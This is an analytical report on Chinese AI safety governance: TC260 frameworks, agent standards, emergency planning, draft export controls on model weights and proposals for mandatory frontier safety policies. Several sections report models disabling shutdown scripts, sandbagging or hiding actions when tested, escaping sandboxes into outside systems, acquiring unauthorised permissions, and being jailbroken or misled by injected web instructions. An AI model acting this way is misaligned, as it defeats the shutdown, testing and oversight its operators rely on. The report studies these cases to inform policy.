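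| Open weights | No developed treatment | Defects spread to derived models, and criminals can train "malicious models" | Users can remove safeguards, and nobody can repair every copy |
| Agents | No separate category | No separate category | A risk category and an appendix of their own |

The framework's first edition dates from 9 September 2024, five months before CnAISDA existed, according to SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), an English text from a European standards project in China. Its language on loss of control was tentative, with TC260 writing that it could not rule out that future AI would compete with humans for control. Still, *AI Safety in China #17* described the treatment of such risks as substantial for a first Chinese framework.

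Sheehan and Singer (2025) analysed the second edition in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*. The edition's drafters included many of the country's leading AI policy experts, as well as companies such as Alibaba and Huawei. The drafters recommended that humans keep the final decision at critical stages and that operators have "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations. An expert commentary on the CAC's website raised the possibility of "AI breaking loose" and threatening human survival.

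Version 2.0 was also the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights. Its only proposed remedy was stronger assessment of how flaws spread from one model to the next, which Sheehan and Singer found unsatisfying. TC260's restraint is understandable, since Chinese developers have built much of their international standing on open-weight models.

### What the 2026 edition adds

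The third edition came out on 14 September 2026, at the opening of a national cybersecurity week. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that TC260 wrote it with research institutes and companies to respond to new trends in AI. This edition is more concrete than the earlier ones.

The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says that AI already shows signs of recursive self-improvement, in which a system helps to improve itself and so speeds up its own progress. It asks whether the speed and direction of the technology will exceed what humans can foresee and control, and calls for vigilance. In 2024, TC260 discussed loss of control as something a future AI might cause, whereas the 2026 preface describes a process that could lead to it as already under way.

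A box on "unintended autonomous behaviour" then lists reported cases. Some models, told to shut down, rewrote or disabled the shutdown script and kept working on their task. Others detected that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse or hid what they had done. In the last example, models trying to raise their test scores broke out of isolation and into real outside systems.

TC260 attributes the cases to industry reports and names no company. The last case closely resembles the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by OpenAI agents that had escaped. If that is the source, a foreign accident reached an official Chinese document in about two months, which suggests that TC260 follows the field closely. It is weaker evidence of candour, because reporting an American failure does not embarrass Beijing. The Straits Times reports that a Chinese model,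 Moonshot's Kimi K3, also evaded a British test environment in August.

An emergency stop of the kind recommended in 2025 is useful only if the model does not interfere with it, and TC260 now reports that some models have done so. TC260 also concludes that such behaviour casts doubt on safety evaluations, which China relies on to license chatbots.

TC260 acknowledges that users can remove, weaken or bypass the safeguards of open-weight models, and that no repair will reach every copy. In the same paragraph it criticises closed models because their developers design the safeguards alone and outsiders cannot check them. Both criticisms are fair, but the developer of a closed model can repair it after an accident. Presenting the two weaknesses side by side therefore understates the seriousness of the open-weight one, which cannot be reversed.

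Version 3.0 also grades risk. According to OhmyNews, there are five levels, and each industry is to work out its own detailed rules. The grade depends on where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it. A model that recommends films would presumably rank below the same model running a power station, and a pilot project at one station below a nationwide system. This is sensible for AI in ordinary use but fits a frontier model in a laboratory less well, because a model without users or an application can be graded only on its intelligence. Version 3.0 does contain safety guidelines for research and development, the stage that the Interim Measures leave out, but developers do not have to follow them.

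The appendix on agents covers AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, such as sending messages or running programs. OhmyNews compares the appendix's procedure to personnel management. The operator gives each agent its own identity, so that investigators can trace what it did, and grants it only the permissions its task requires. A human approves any high-risk operation. When the agent's work is finished, the operator withdraws its credentials and shuts down any processes still running.

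These are good precautions against an agent that makes mistakes or is hacked. They are less reliable when a model acquires permissions nobody gave it, a behaviour TC260 describes elsewhere in the document, because an operator can't withdraw credentials it doesn't know the agent has.

### Innovation first, and export controls as a danger

TC260's opening statement of principles gives equal weight to development and security, calling the promotion of innovation the "first priority" and the prevention of risk the "starting point" of the work. Under these principles, regulators should tolerate experiments and use "sandboxes", controlled settings where companies can try new products and correct mistakes. They should also act promptly against risks to human survival. The statement also calls for research on shared international guidelines for catastrophic AI risks. It doesn't explain what officials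 should do when a profitable model might also be dangerous.

The list of risks built into AI itself includes a political grievance. TC260 accuses "individual countries" of using technological monopolies and export controls to cut off supplies of chips, software and services. The obvious target is the United States, which restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China. The grievance appears in the list partly because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. Losing a supplier would be a real problem for a hospital that relies on AI. But a shortage of the best chips also makes it harder to train the most powerful models, so removing export controls could make supplies more secure while increasing the danger of losing control. Because the framework counts both as safety problems, it could be used to argue for or against export controls.

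### The emergency system

Since the SARS epidemic of 2003, China has built a general system for handling emergencies, and the February 2025 plan extends it to AI. The Emergency Response Law divides the work into four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring and warning, response and rescue, and recovery. The law grades disasters, accidents and public health emergencies as particularly serious, serious, relatively serious or ordinary, and more serious grades involve higher levels of government.

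TC260 adapted this approach in a voluntary guide to AI emergencies, released on 22 September 2025. The guide classifies AI incidents by type and grades them by severity, so that a company and its regulator can agree on what they are facing. According to *AI Safety in China #23*, the guide lays procedural and institutional foundations but mentions the risks of frontier models only briefly.

Suppose an AI agent at a company in Shenzhen obtains the password to an outside server and copies itself there. Prevention would have meant limiting the agent's permissions and rehearsing a shutdown. Monitoring would mean noticing the unusual login and warning the authorities. In the response phase, engineers would cut the agent's network access, cancel its passwords and search for copies. Meanwhile, officials would decide how serious the incident was and who should take charge. Recovery would mean restoring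 the affected systems and finding the cause.

The four phases work well for an accident of this size, and having a procedure in advance is better than improvising. The response becomes harder if the agent hides its copies or if engineers cannot tell whether they have found them all. Recovery can begin only once somebody has regained control. A flood recedes by itself and an epidemic can die out, but an AI system that resists its operators might not stop on its own, so nearly all the protection against the worst cases has to come from prevention and monitoring. The guide offers little help with either because it barely discusses frontier models.

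### From agent warnings to a mandatory standard

AI agents became an urgent subject in China because of OpenClaw, which spread rapidly among Chinese users in early 2026. *AI Safety in China #26* reports that the industry ministry published a warning in its vulnerability database on 5 February. In March the national cybersecurity emergency team warned of malicious plug-ins and of instructions hidden in web pages that could trick the agent into leaking data. The Ministry of State Security then issued a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", and the topic passed a million views on a social network.

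On 20 March, TC260 created a working group on AI safety. Its chair, Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" at the group's first meeting. Two weeks later, TC260 included agent safety among its six priorities for the year.

In May the CAC, the state planning agency and the industry ministry issued a joint policy on agents. It tells developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents. Users should know which decisions an agent makes by itself and keep the final say. The policy lists "operational loss of control" as a security risk, along with poisoned data and manipulated algorithms.

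The policy is also meant to spread agents through the economy. Its opening, translated by the newsletter Sinocism, presents it as a way to carry out the State Council's "AI+" plan, which promotes AI in every sector. An unofficial English text, *chinas first policy framework for ai* (2026), shows that the ministries support mandatory standards in healthcare, transport, media and public safety, but only encourage companies to comply with most other standards.

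A mandatory national standard on agent safety would go further. MLex's *China advances AI-agent governance with draft security guide, mandatory standard* (2026) reported on 30 July that the authorities had recently approved the project. Standard setters published a separate draft at the same time on how agents should interact with one another and with outside tools. Work on the mandatory standard had begun by mid-September, according to Outlook India. In the same article, Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, describes the standard as the first of its kind in the world. It was still being drafted and was not yet binding.

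The standard's requirements are uncertain, but TC260's earlier work gives some indication of them. AI Safety in China describes a 90-page TC260 report on agents that proposes eight new standards, six of them for the next year or two. The report deals mostly with near-term problems such as data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread between agents. It also recommends limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene.

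Chinese documents use "loss of control" to cover both an office assistant that deletes the wrong files and an AI that copies itself and competes with humans for power. A rule against the first would help somewhat with the second, because both call for limited permissions and a working off switch. But a company could satisfy such a rule without ever testing whether its model would try to deceive it.

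### What each document can compel

The instruments differ in how much force they carry, and the ones that discuss loss of control in the most detail carry the least.

| Instrument | Legal force | Relevance to loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Law, as revised in October 2025 | Binding law | Supports AI risk monitoring in general terms, with no new legal requirements for AI |
| Mandatory standard on agent safety | Binding once in force; being drafted in September 2026 | Depends on the final text |
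| National Emergency Response Plan (February 2025) | Directs party and government bodies | Includes AI among the dangers to prepare for |
| Agent policy (May 2026) | Official policy that guides regulators and developers | Names "operational loss of control" |
| AI emergency guide (September 2025) | Voluntary | Touches on frontier risks briefly |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0 to 3.0 | Voluntary | Discusses it at length |
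| Politburo session and Xi's Shanghai speech | No legal force, but great political authority | Set the goal of human control |

In China, a leader's statements can influence officials even without legal force. A provincial official who hears the general secretary demand human control over AI has good reason to show that he is responding, but he can do so by holding a conference or opening a laboratory. If engineers at a company want to hold back a competitive model, they have no specific legal duty to cite.

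Voluntary documents can quickly become rules. TC260 published a draft plan of technical standards four months after the first framework, and Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding rules much faster than the United States would. They also note that the labelling of AI-generated content was the first part of the plan to come into effect.

### A real priority or a secondary one

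In a report on AI safety, CAICT, the think tank under the industry ministry, proposed ranking risks by three variables, including severity and likelihood. *AI Safety in China #24* reports that CAICT rated loss of control a medium-to-low priority because it considered the risk unlikely in the near term. CAICT's judgement matters more than an ordinary think tank's because it has a central role in Chinese AI standards and safety testing.

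CAICT knew about this risk when it ranked it below others. Its report discusses "alignment resistance", a model's resistance to having its values corrected. *ChinAI #343* (2026), by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, examines a CAICT report that appears to be the same one. Ding finds that the team behind it, which includes people from the industry and police ministries, follows foreign research closely and cites a failure of "value alignment" among the unknown risks.

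CAICT ranked loss of control low because it seemed unlikely to happen soon, which was not an unusual judgement at the time. But that reasoning makes sense only for harms that a government can observe and correct as they grow. CAICT made its ranking before the Hugging Face intrusion, and officials may well rank the danger higher today.

Loss of control has returned to the official list of risks, but CAICT has been slower to publish evidence about how Chinese models perform. Its safety benchmark of April 2024 covered power-seeking and hostility to humanity, but the results it published during 2025 dealt only with factual errors and the security of coding models. In February 2026 it released a second version of the benchmark with a section on frontier safety, including deception and loss of control. The tests it announced for the first half of that year covered only some of the new risks.

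There is still a good case that the leadership's attention is real. TC260 now has a permanent working group on AI safety, the mandatory standard would bind companies that prefer voluntary rules, and officials began describing specific failures soon after those failures occurred. Sheehan and Singer also find that the 2025 edition expresses a fear that AI could escape the Communist Party's control, which gives the leadership a selfish reason to act.

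ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, from May 2026, is more cautious. It says AI safety has risen much higher on Beijing's agenda, but the leaders haven't made up their minds about it. The record since then mostly fits that description. Sheehan and Singer judged in 2025 that China gave development more weight than risk in both rhetoric and practice, and TC260 has since stated in writing that innovation comes first. Political content remains the danger for which Beijing has repeatedly imposed binding duties on AI companies. A mandatory agent standard would be the first clear departure from that pattern if it required developers to test for deception and resistance to shutdown, but not if it covered only passwords and data leaks.

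## What China asks of its most advanced AI developers

China's AI rules do not clearly oblige developers to check whether a new model could help a novice make a biological weapon, or to report that ability or stop work if they find it. Most binding requirements apply only once a developer offers the model to the public, and they have been weakest on the publication of model weights, which is irreversible. In October 2026 the Commerce Ministry proposed export controls that cover weights, though only some of these controls are motivated by safety.

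### From training to a serious incident

| Stage | Required | Recommended | Left to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Ethics review of projects that may pose ethical risks | TC260's guidelines for research and development | Whether to test for dangerous capabilities, and whether to stop if a test finds them |
| Internal use | No filing of the model | Narrow permissions for agents and human approval of high-risk operations | How much access staff and agents get |
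| Public service | Security assessment and filing with the CAC | The tests in GB/T 45654, mostly on content | Dangerous capability evaluations |
| Publication of weights | Since 16 October 2026, registration of some transfers abroad | Assessment of how flaws spread to derived models | Whether and when to publish |
| Serious incident | Reporting to the authorities | TC260's emergency guide | Most of the technical response |

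Chinese officials can also act without a specific rule. In 2023, companies held back their chatbots for months while the CAC finished the Interim Measures, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. In December 2025, the American company Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore. Chinese authorities reviewed the deal and forced its reversal, as ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) recounts. If the leadership learned that a laboratory was about to release a model that could help people build weapons, it could very probably stop the release.

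But someone has to tell the leadership what a model can do, and during training and internal use, only the engineers and their managers know. Reporting a dangerous ability could prevent them from launching the model, while a competitor that never ran the test would have nothing to report. China has no rule requiring every frontier developer to run the same tests. Such a rule would remove this reason not to test.

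Current regulations require incident reporting, according to Zhang and colleagues, but it starts too late to fill the gap. TC260's voluntary emergency guide covers AI-generated cyberattacks, model tampering and hidden backdoors, and recommends automatic monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs. A break-in by an agent at another company's server would presumably count as an incident. A model's deception of its testers might not count if it harmed nobody, although that is the kind of near miss a government would most want to hear about.

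### What the companies have promised

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Baidu, Alibaba, DeepSeek and ByteDance, signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments under the state-backed China AI Industry Alliance. They promised to assess the safety of models before releasing them and to keep testing them afterwards. The tests were to include red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave, and checks on alignment, meaning whether a model acts as its developers intend. The companies also promised to fix vulnerabilities promptly.

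The alliance's commitments changed in July 2025, at a World AI Conference session convened by CnAISDA. Signatories also promised to strengthen their assessment of how people might abuse AI "in frontier fields", which Zhang and colleagues read as a possible reference to catastrophic misuse. Five companies signed the commitments for the first time.

These promises don't set a level of danger at which a company must hold a model back. A signatory could find a serious problem, make a modest repair, release the model and still claim to have kept its word. A frontier safety policy is meant to prevent this by having the developer publish in advance which test results will trigger which precautions. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, such policies usually include conditions for halting development if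 the safeguards aren't ready. They also commit developers to testing on a timetable, taking care not to underestimate what a model can do, and accepting some oversight.

In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a non-profit developer, and Concordia AI published a template for such a policy, the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. It covers cyberattacks, biological threats, loss of control and other dangers. For each, it sets a yellow line, which serves as an early warning, and a red line, beyond which the risk is unacceptable. A developer whose model approaches a yellow line should add protections and oversight before going further. Crossing a red line can lead to limits on further development or public release.

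One red line in biology is a model that makes it easier to acquire and spread harmful agents. The developer predicts the model's abilities before training, using scaling laws (statistical relationships between a model's size, training and performance). It then tests the finished model before release and monitors it afterwards. The recommended tests include WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge, and LAB-Bench, which measures skills used in biological research.

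The tests score answers to questions, so they don't directly measure the change in the world that the line about barriers describes. Deciding what score means that a novice has become dangerous is a difficult scientific judgement. A high score is a good reason to bring in specialists, so the tests suit a yellow line much better than a red one. Companies don't have to adopt the template.

The number of developers worldwide with a frontier safety policy more than doubled in 2025 to at least twelve, according to a November update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). No leading Chinese company was known to have published one at that time. One may have done so in the year or so since, but what the companies have described falls short of such a policy. The Indian newspaper Mint reports that DeepSeek carries out safety assessments and red teaming, that Alibaba's Qwen team has principles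 on reliability and human oversight, and that Tencent has a safety framework for data, algorithms and operations. In Mint's account, none of the three names a capability that would stop a release.

Test results are also scarce. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and offensive cyber abilities, but it did not disclose the results. CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, has been more open about coding models. In November 2025 it reported on fifteen models from Zhipu (now Z.ai), DeepSeek and Qwen, and rated two high risk. One of its concerns was how often people without expertise could obtain complete attack code. This assessment comes close to a dangerous capability evaluation and shows that a state-affiliated body will publish unwelcome findings about Chinese products.

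### What independent tests have found

Concordia AI also runs a Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which tracks models from Chinese and foreign developers and gives each a Risk Index in four areas. An early edition, *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, reported that the highest index reached so far had risen in a year by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control.

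These figures cannot fall, because they record the riskiest model released to date. They don't measure the typical model, and developers differed widely. The index stayed low in all four areas for OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models. For models from DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and the Shanghai company MiniMax, it peaked early and then fell, including for cyberattacks. So at least some Chinese developers could make their models safer without a binding rule, although their models started out riskier.

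The headline finding of Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* was that, by the first quarter of 2026, safeguards against misuse were improving while loss-of-control safety was stagnating. A likely reason is that misuse begins with a user's request, and developers have years of practice in training models to refuse requests. Chinese developers have had more practice than most, since the CAC's licensing tests reward refusals. But training a model to refuse more often does not stop it from deceiving its testers or working around a restriction, because it can do either without receiving a forbidden request.

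Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July 2026 and reported in August that the risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. The new version may have changed how the platform measures risk, so the size of the increase is weaker evidence than its direction. Concordia AI can use the platform to warn developers and officials, but it has no power to delay a release.

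The Beijing company Moonshot did not respond when Reuters asked about Kimi K3's evasion of a British test environment, also in August. Mint reports that the company did begin a review after outside researchers got Kimi's agents to provide information on assassinations and biological weapons. By the end of October, Concordia AI was reporting new curbs on using Kimi for offensive hacking.

Moonshot therefore responded to outside criticism, but it had already published K3's weights. If the curbs apply to the company's own service, they don't affect copies that other people run, and retraining the model would still leave the old version in circulation. Z.ai was more careful with its next model, GLM-5.3, which it released in stages. A staged release gives a developer time to find problems while it can still change or withdraw the model. GLM-5.3's weights were public by 22 October, according to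 EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

### Why the state has allowed open weights

Chinese companies have commercial reasons to publish their best models. Scientific American reported that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 in July 2026 because it had run out of computing capacity. The company still planned to release the full weights within days. Releasing weights lets customers run a model themselves when its developer cannot get enough chips to serve them. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* adds that open release has helped Chinese start-ups attract attention, investors and talent, and that cheap open models challenge the high prices of American rivals.

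The government also benefits from open models. In July, 29 countries signed on as founding members of the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization, which promises to narrow the AI gap between rich and developing countries. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* argues that open models also carry Chinese technical standards into those countries. If Beijing banned developers from publishing weights, it would have much less to offer them.

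Open weights have some safety benefits. When escaped OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the platform used Z.ai's open GLM-5.2 to analyse the intrusion because more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful. Both defenders and attackers can inspect, adapt and run an open model without anyone's permission.

GLM-5.2 made the risks of this openness harder to ignore. In June 2026, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) described it as matching models like Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at carrying out tasks on their own. *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the risk-analysis company RANE, calls it almost as good as Anthropic's Mythos at finding software vulnerabilities. That same month, the United States temporarily barred foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models because of the models' hacking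 abilities. If RANE's comparison is right, anyone in the world could download from a Chinese company roughly the same abilities that the United States was trying to keep from foreigners. However, the comparison may overstate GLM-5.2's abilities, since a joint American and British evaluation cited by Lawfare placed a later model, Kimi K3, about six months behind the American frontier.

In early July the Commerce Ministry called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access to their best models. The options went as far as barring public release, according to the American think tank CNAS (2026). Officials also considered making it an offence under the National Security Law to steal or leak model technology, and restricting funding for AI start-ups. In *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), the Washington think tank FDD interpreted the talks as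 a sign of growing concern about cyber capabilities. Analysis in Lawfare predicted that regulators would eventually restrict the most capable open models, because hacking with Chinese models would embarrass the Communist Party.

### The October 2026 draft export controls

On 16 October the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement No. 48, which proposes adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of technologies that are banned from export or need an export licence. Twenty-three of them concern AI. According to the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026), six of these would be banned from export and 17 would need a licence.

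An exporter would need a licence for a large model's core technology, including its weights, source code and architecture, if the model meets any one of three tests:

| Test | Chinese models it covers |
|---|---|
| At least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) in training | None released by 20 October 2026; the largest used about 2 × 10²⁵ |
| At least 2 trillion parameters | Four: Moonshot's Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 |
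| A place in the world's top ten on a recognised measure | Depends on which rankings officials use |

The coverage figures come from ChinaTalk, which relies on estimates by the research organisation Epoch AI. Chinese laboratories are short of chips, so a threshold based on computing power misses their models. Many also use a design called mixture of experts, in which only a small part of a very large model is active for any one task. These models have high parameter counts but need relatively little computing power, so the second test covers some that the first doesn't. But a company could stay below the second threshold by building a model with just under 2 trillion parameters.

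The outright bans are closer to a rule about dangerous capabilities. Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* describes the banned cyber technologies as AI with high success rates at writing and running malicious code, evading defences, escaping sandboxes and copying itself. Researchers concerned about loss of control worry about escape and self-replication, and two Chinese ministries propose to measure these abilities and attach legal consequences to them. But the ban would apply only to exports, so a laboratory could still build such a system and use it in China. It is also unclear whether the ban would cover a general-purpose model that happens to have these abilities. Jincheng Tongda & Neal suggest that the classification may depend on whether a system is aimed at sensitive targets such as critical infrastructure or defence.

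Suppose a company has a model with 3 trillion parameters that falls under the licensing rules but not the bans. Foreigners could use it through an app or an online connection without a licence, because the company would keep the weights. Installing the model on a foreign customer's servers would need a licence. The company could get an automatic licence to put the model on its own cloud abroad. According to Xinhua, the ministry says automatic licences will in practice let exporters report and export at once. Publishing the weights would also qualify for an automatic licence, and the controls would no longer apply to the weights once they were public.

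This order is partly backwards from a safety standpoint. Light rules for online access make sense, because the company can cut off a user who abuses the model. But the draft makes it harder to send the weights to one known customer than to release them to the whole world, even though the open release is more dangerous. Colville thinks the priority is to monitor open releases, not to obstruct them. He adds that the ministries would gain leverage they could later use to delay or block a release. China has no established procedure for automatic licences in technology exports, so it is unknown how quickly they would be issued. For imported goods, such licences usually take ten working days.

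One part of the announcement has applied since 16 October. Before exporters sell a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad or pass control of it to a foreign owner, they must register the transfer. They must also register deals that were under way when the rule took effect. Registration is not a licence. Jincheng Tongda & Neal describe its purpose as learning what is leaving the country and guarding against possible risks. The registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-source releases. However, Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) describes the range of activities that companies must register as unsettled.

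Companies kept publishing despite the draft. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was available for download within a week of the announcement. Four days after the announcement, DeepSeek released DeepInfer, software that helps models run more efficiently and that the new rules might cover. The draft exempts technology already in the public domain, so companies have a reason to publish before the rules are final.

The ministries accepted comments until 15 November. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), dated 3 December, still describes the additions as a proposal, although the law firm may have written it before the deadline. The bans and licences therefore seem to have remained in draft into December, and the registration duty continues until a final catalogue takes effect.

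### Safety or strategic advantage

The Commerce Ministry gives safety as its first reason for the export controls. Its spokesperson cited the risk that non-state actors or malicious entities could use the technology to attack critical systems, and said the controls aimed to ensure that AI "remains under human control", as translated in The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). The ban on malicious-code technology fits that explanation, as does a proposed ban in the biomedical part of the list on exporting techniques for gain-of-function work, which alters microbes to give them new or stronger abilities.

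Much of the rest of China's export control list fits poorly with the aim of preventing a catastrophe. It includes twelve solar technologies, which nobody could use to cause one, as well as designs for AI and memory chips. A model can also fall under the licensing rules because it ranks in the world's top ten for safety, though a government worried about danger would have no reason to hold back an unusually safe model. In *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, Chinese analysts said the controls were meant to protect national security and prevent the outflow of core technologies. Ryan Etzcorn, an adviser quoted by The Straits Times, sees them as a signal that China will not stand still in industries where it has a growing edge, even as its relations with the West become steadier.

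Chinese officials may not see these aims as separate. ChinaTalk cites a 2020 speech in which Xi Jinping called protecting intellectual property a matter of national security. Still, the aims conflict over open weights. Safety and the protection of secrets would both call for tighter control than the draft proposes, but the ministries chose to keep Chinese models spreading and to gain a way to monitor and perhaps stop them. Most of the package therefore looks like a tool for strategic advantage, though it also reflects a real but narrow concern about cyberattacks and dangerous biology.

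### Comparison with American states and the European Union

California, New York and the European Union have taken a different approach, in which developers write plans for managing catastrophic risk and report accidents quickly. California and New York do this through state laws, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) and the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The EU uses a voluntary code. Developers that follow it can use it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act, and those that don't have to demonstrate compliance another way.

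| Subject | China | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Filing of public services since 2023 | January 2026 | January 2027 | Published July 2025 |
| Plan for catastrophic risks | Not required | Publish and follow one | Publish and implement one | Adopt one before putting a model on the market |
| Dangers the developer must consider | Mainly content, discrimination and rights | Weapons, cyberattacks and models that evade control | Catastrophic misuse and loss of control | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation |
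| Deadline for urgent reports | No fixed period in the Interim Measures | 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours for safety incidents | Two days for severe damage to critical infrastructure, five for serious cyber breaches |

Two features of the EU code would help with the information problem in China. Developers must define at least one level of danger that no current model has reached and estimate when their models might pass it, which gives officials time to prepare. The code also does not treat reporting a serious incident as an admission of wrongdoing. Engineers would have less reason to hide a near miss if they could report it on those terms.

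None of these systems requires a filing like the CAC's before launch, so they rely on developers to follow their own plans and on outsiders to notice when they don't. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77* reports that in the summer of 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that SpaceXAI may have broken California law by not publishing transparency documents for a new model. The group could make this accusation only because the law requires publication. No Chinese rule requires developers to write a plan to follow, so a Chinese group could not check a company against one.

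Copying the American rules directly would not work in China. SB 53 applies from 10²⁶ operations of training compute, the same figure as in Announcement No. 48. No Chinese model released by late October 2026 had reached that threshold, so a Chinese version that used it would not have covered any developer.

### The proposal to make frontier safety policies mandatory

Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Chinese universities, want regulators to require tests for catastrophic risk and to make frontier developers maintain frontier safety policies. They define a catastrophe as an event that causes at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage, consistent with the top level in China's plan for natural disasters. They compare their proposal to building codes that prevent fires, rather than to fire escapes. It would fall under prevention and monitoring, two of the four phases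 of China's emergency system.

The laboratory from the beginning of this section would then have written its policy before training the model. The policy would state which tests for biological weapons engineers run, how often they run them and what score counts as dangerous. If the model reached that score, the company would have to apply the precautions it had promised, such as limiting access to the weights and cancelling an open release. Monitoring would mean repeating the tests as the model improved, so that officials could regularly see how close it was to the threshold.

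China already has many of the tools the proposal needs. The CAC's filing process could collect the test results, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory's yellow and red lines could serve as a first draft of the thresholds. In Announcement No. 48, which came out after the proposal, two ministries wrote thresholds for malicious code, escape and self-replication into a draft with legal force. This strengthens the case for the proposal, because a regulator could apply the same measurements to domestic models.

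The idea also has some support among Chinese experts and companies. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a November report with contributors from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei and CAICT, recommends testing AI systems for dangerous capabilities before deployment wherever the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse. It also calls for thresholds set in advance and a way to shut the system down. The report does not represent the views of its contributors' employers, so it does not show that they would accept a binding rule.

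The filing process alone would still not cover training or internal use, so regulators would need a new rule for those stages. Companies would probably object to the cost.

Open-weight releases need stricter treatment than other releases. A developer that runs its own service can promise to watch for suspicious users and block them, but it cannot keep that promise once others have the weights. The tests would also have to measure what the model can do after someone has trained it to stop refusing requests.

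A developer that sets its own thresholds and grades its own tests has an interest in passing, which is also a weakness of California's law. China could assign the testing to CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory or another state-backed body, which would be an advantage over relying on companies' own reports. But that body would need specialists, early access to models and enough independence to fail a company that a powerful ministry is promoting.

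If the policies and results went only to the CAC, only officials could notice a breach. Publishing the policies and at least a summary of the results would let rival companies, university researchers and foreign governments check them too. Chinese regulators already publish lists of services that have completed a filing, so they could add each frontier developer's policy to those lists without building a new system.

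## China's answer to calls to slow AI development

In September 2026 China rejected American calls to slow the development of the most powerful AI. The same week, its foreign ministry agreed that AI could get out of control. China wants to manage that danger through its own standards and talks with the United States. By late November the two governments had agreed in those talks to exchange warnings about serious incidents, but neither had explained how the exchange would work.

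### The American calls and pauses

On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of the American developer Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI (2026) reported that he proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination among the companies on the pace of development, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match that commitment, and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI endorsed the essay.

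Some American laboratories had already voluntarily stopped part of their work after their systems misbehaved. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI described pausing one type of training for two weeks in August and delaying its largest planned training run for longer. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September OpenAI paused training its latest models, according to the Associated Press (2026). Reuters (2026) then reported that the company had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in tests.

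### How China replied

The first Chinese replies came within two days. In an editorial on 13 September, the state newspaper Global Times called Anthropic's proposal a "Cold War playbook" for holding back China's AI and excluding the country from global governance, as the Singapore broadcaster CNA reported. The newspaper's reply was the harshest, but it too accepted that losing control of AI is a real risk, and argued that excluding China would increase it.

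The next day, China Daily, another state newspaper, called the American executives' statements a "coordinated play" to preserve US dominance. It compared their plan to a club that drafts its rules before announcing the guest list. The newspaper objected mainly to who would write the rules, and left open whether China would accept a slowdown it had helped design.

The foreign ministry changed its emphasis within a day. On 14 September its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, criticised "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". On 15 September he told reporters that the speed of AI development made it more important to strengthen safeguards promptly and keep the technology from getting out of control. PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reports that he also wanted the United Nations to play the main role, because no country or company could solve the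 problem alone.

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, was more concerned with American capabilities. When he warned that weekend about threats to China's critical infrastructure, he named two models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. Slower American development would presumably have reduced that threat, but he proposed stronger AI security in China.

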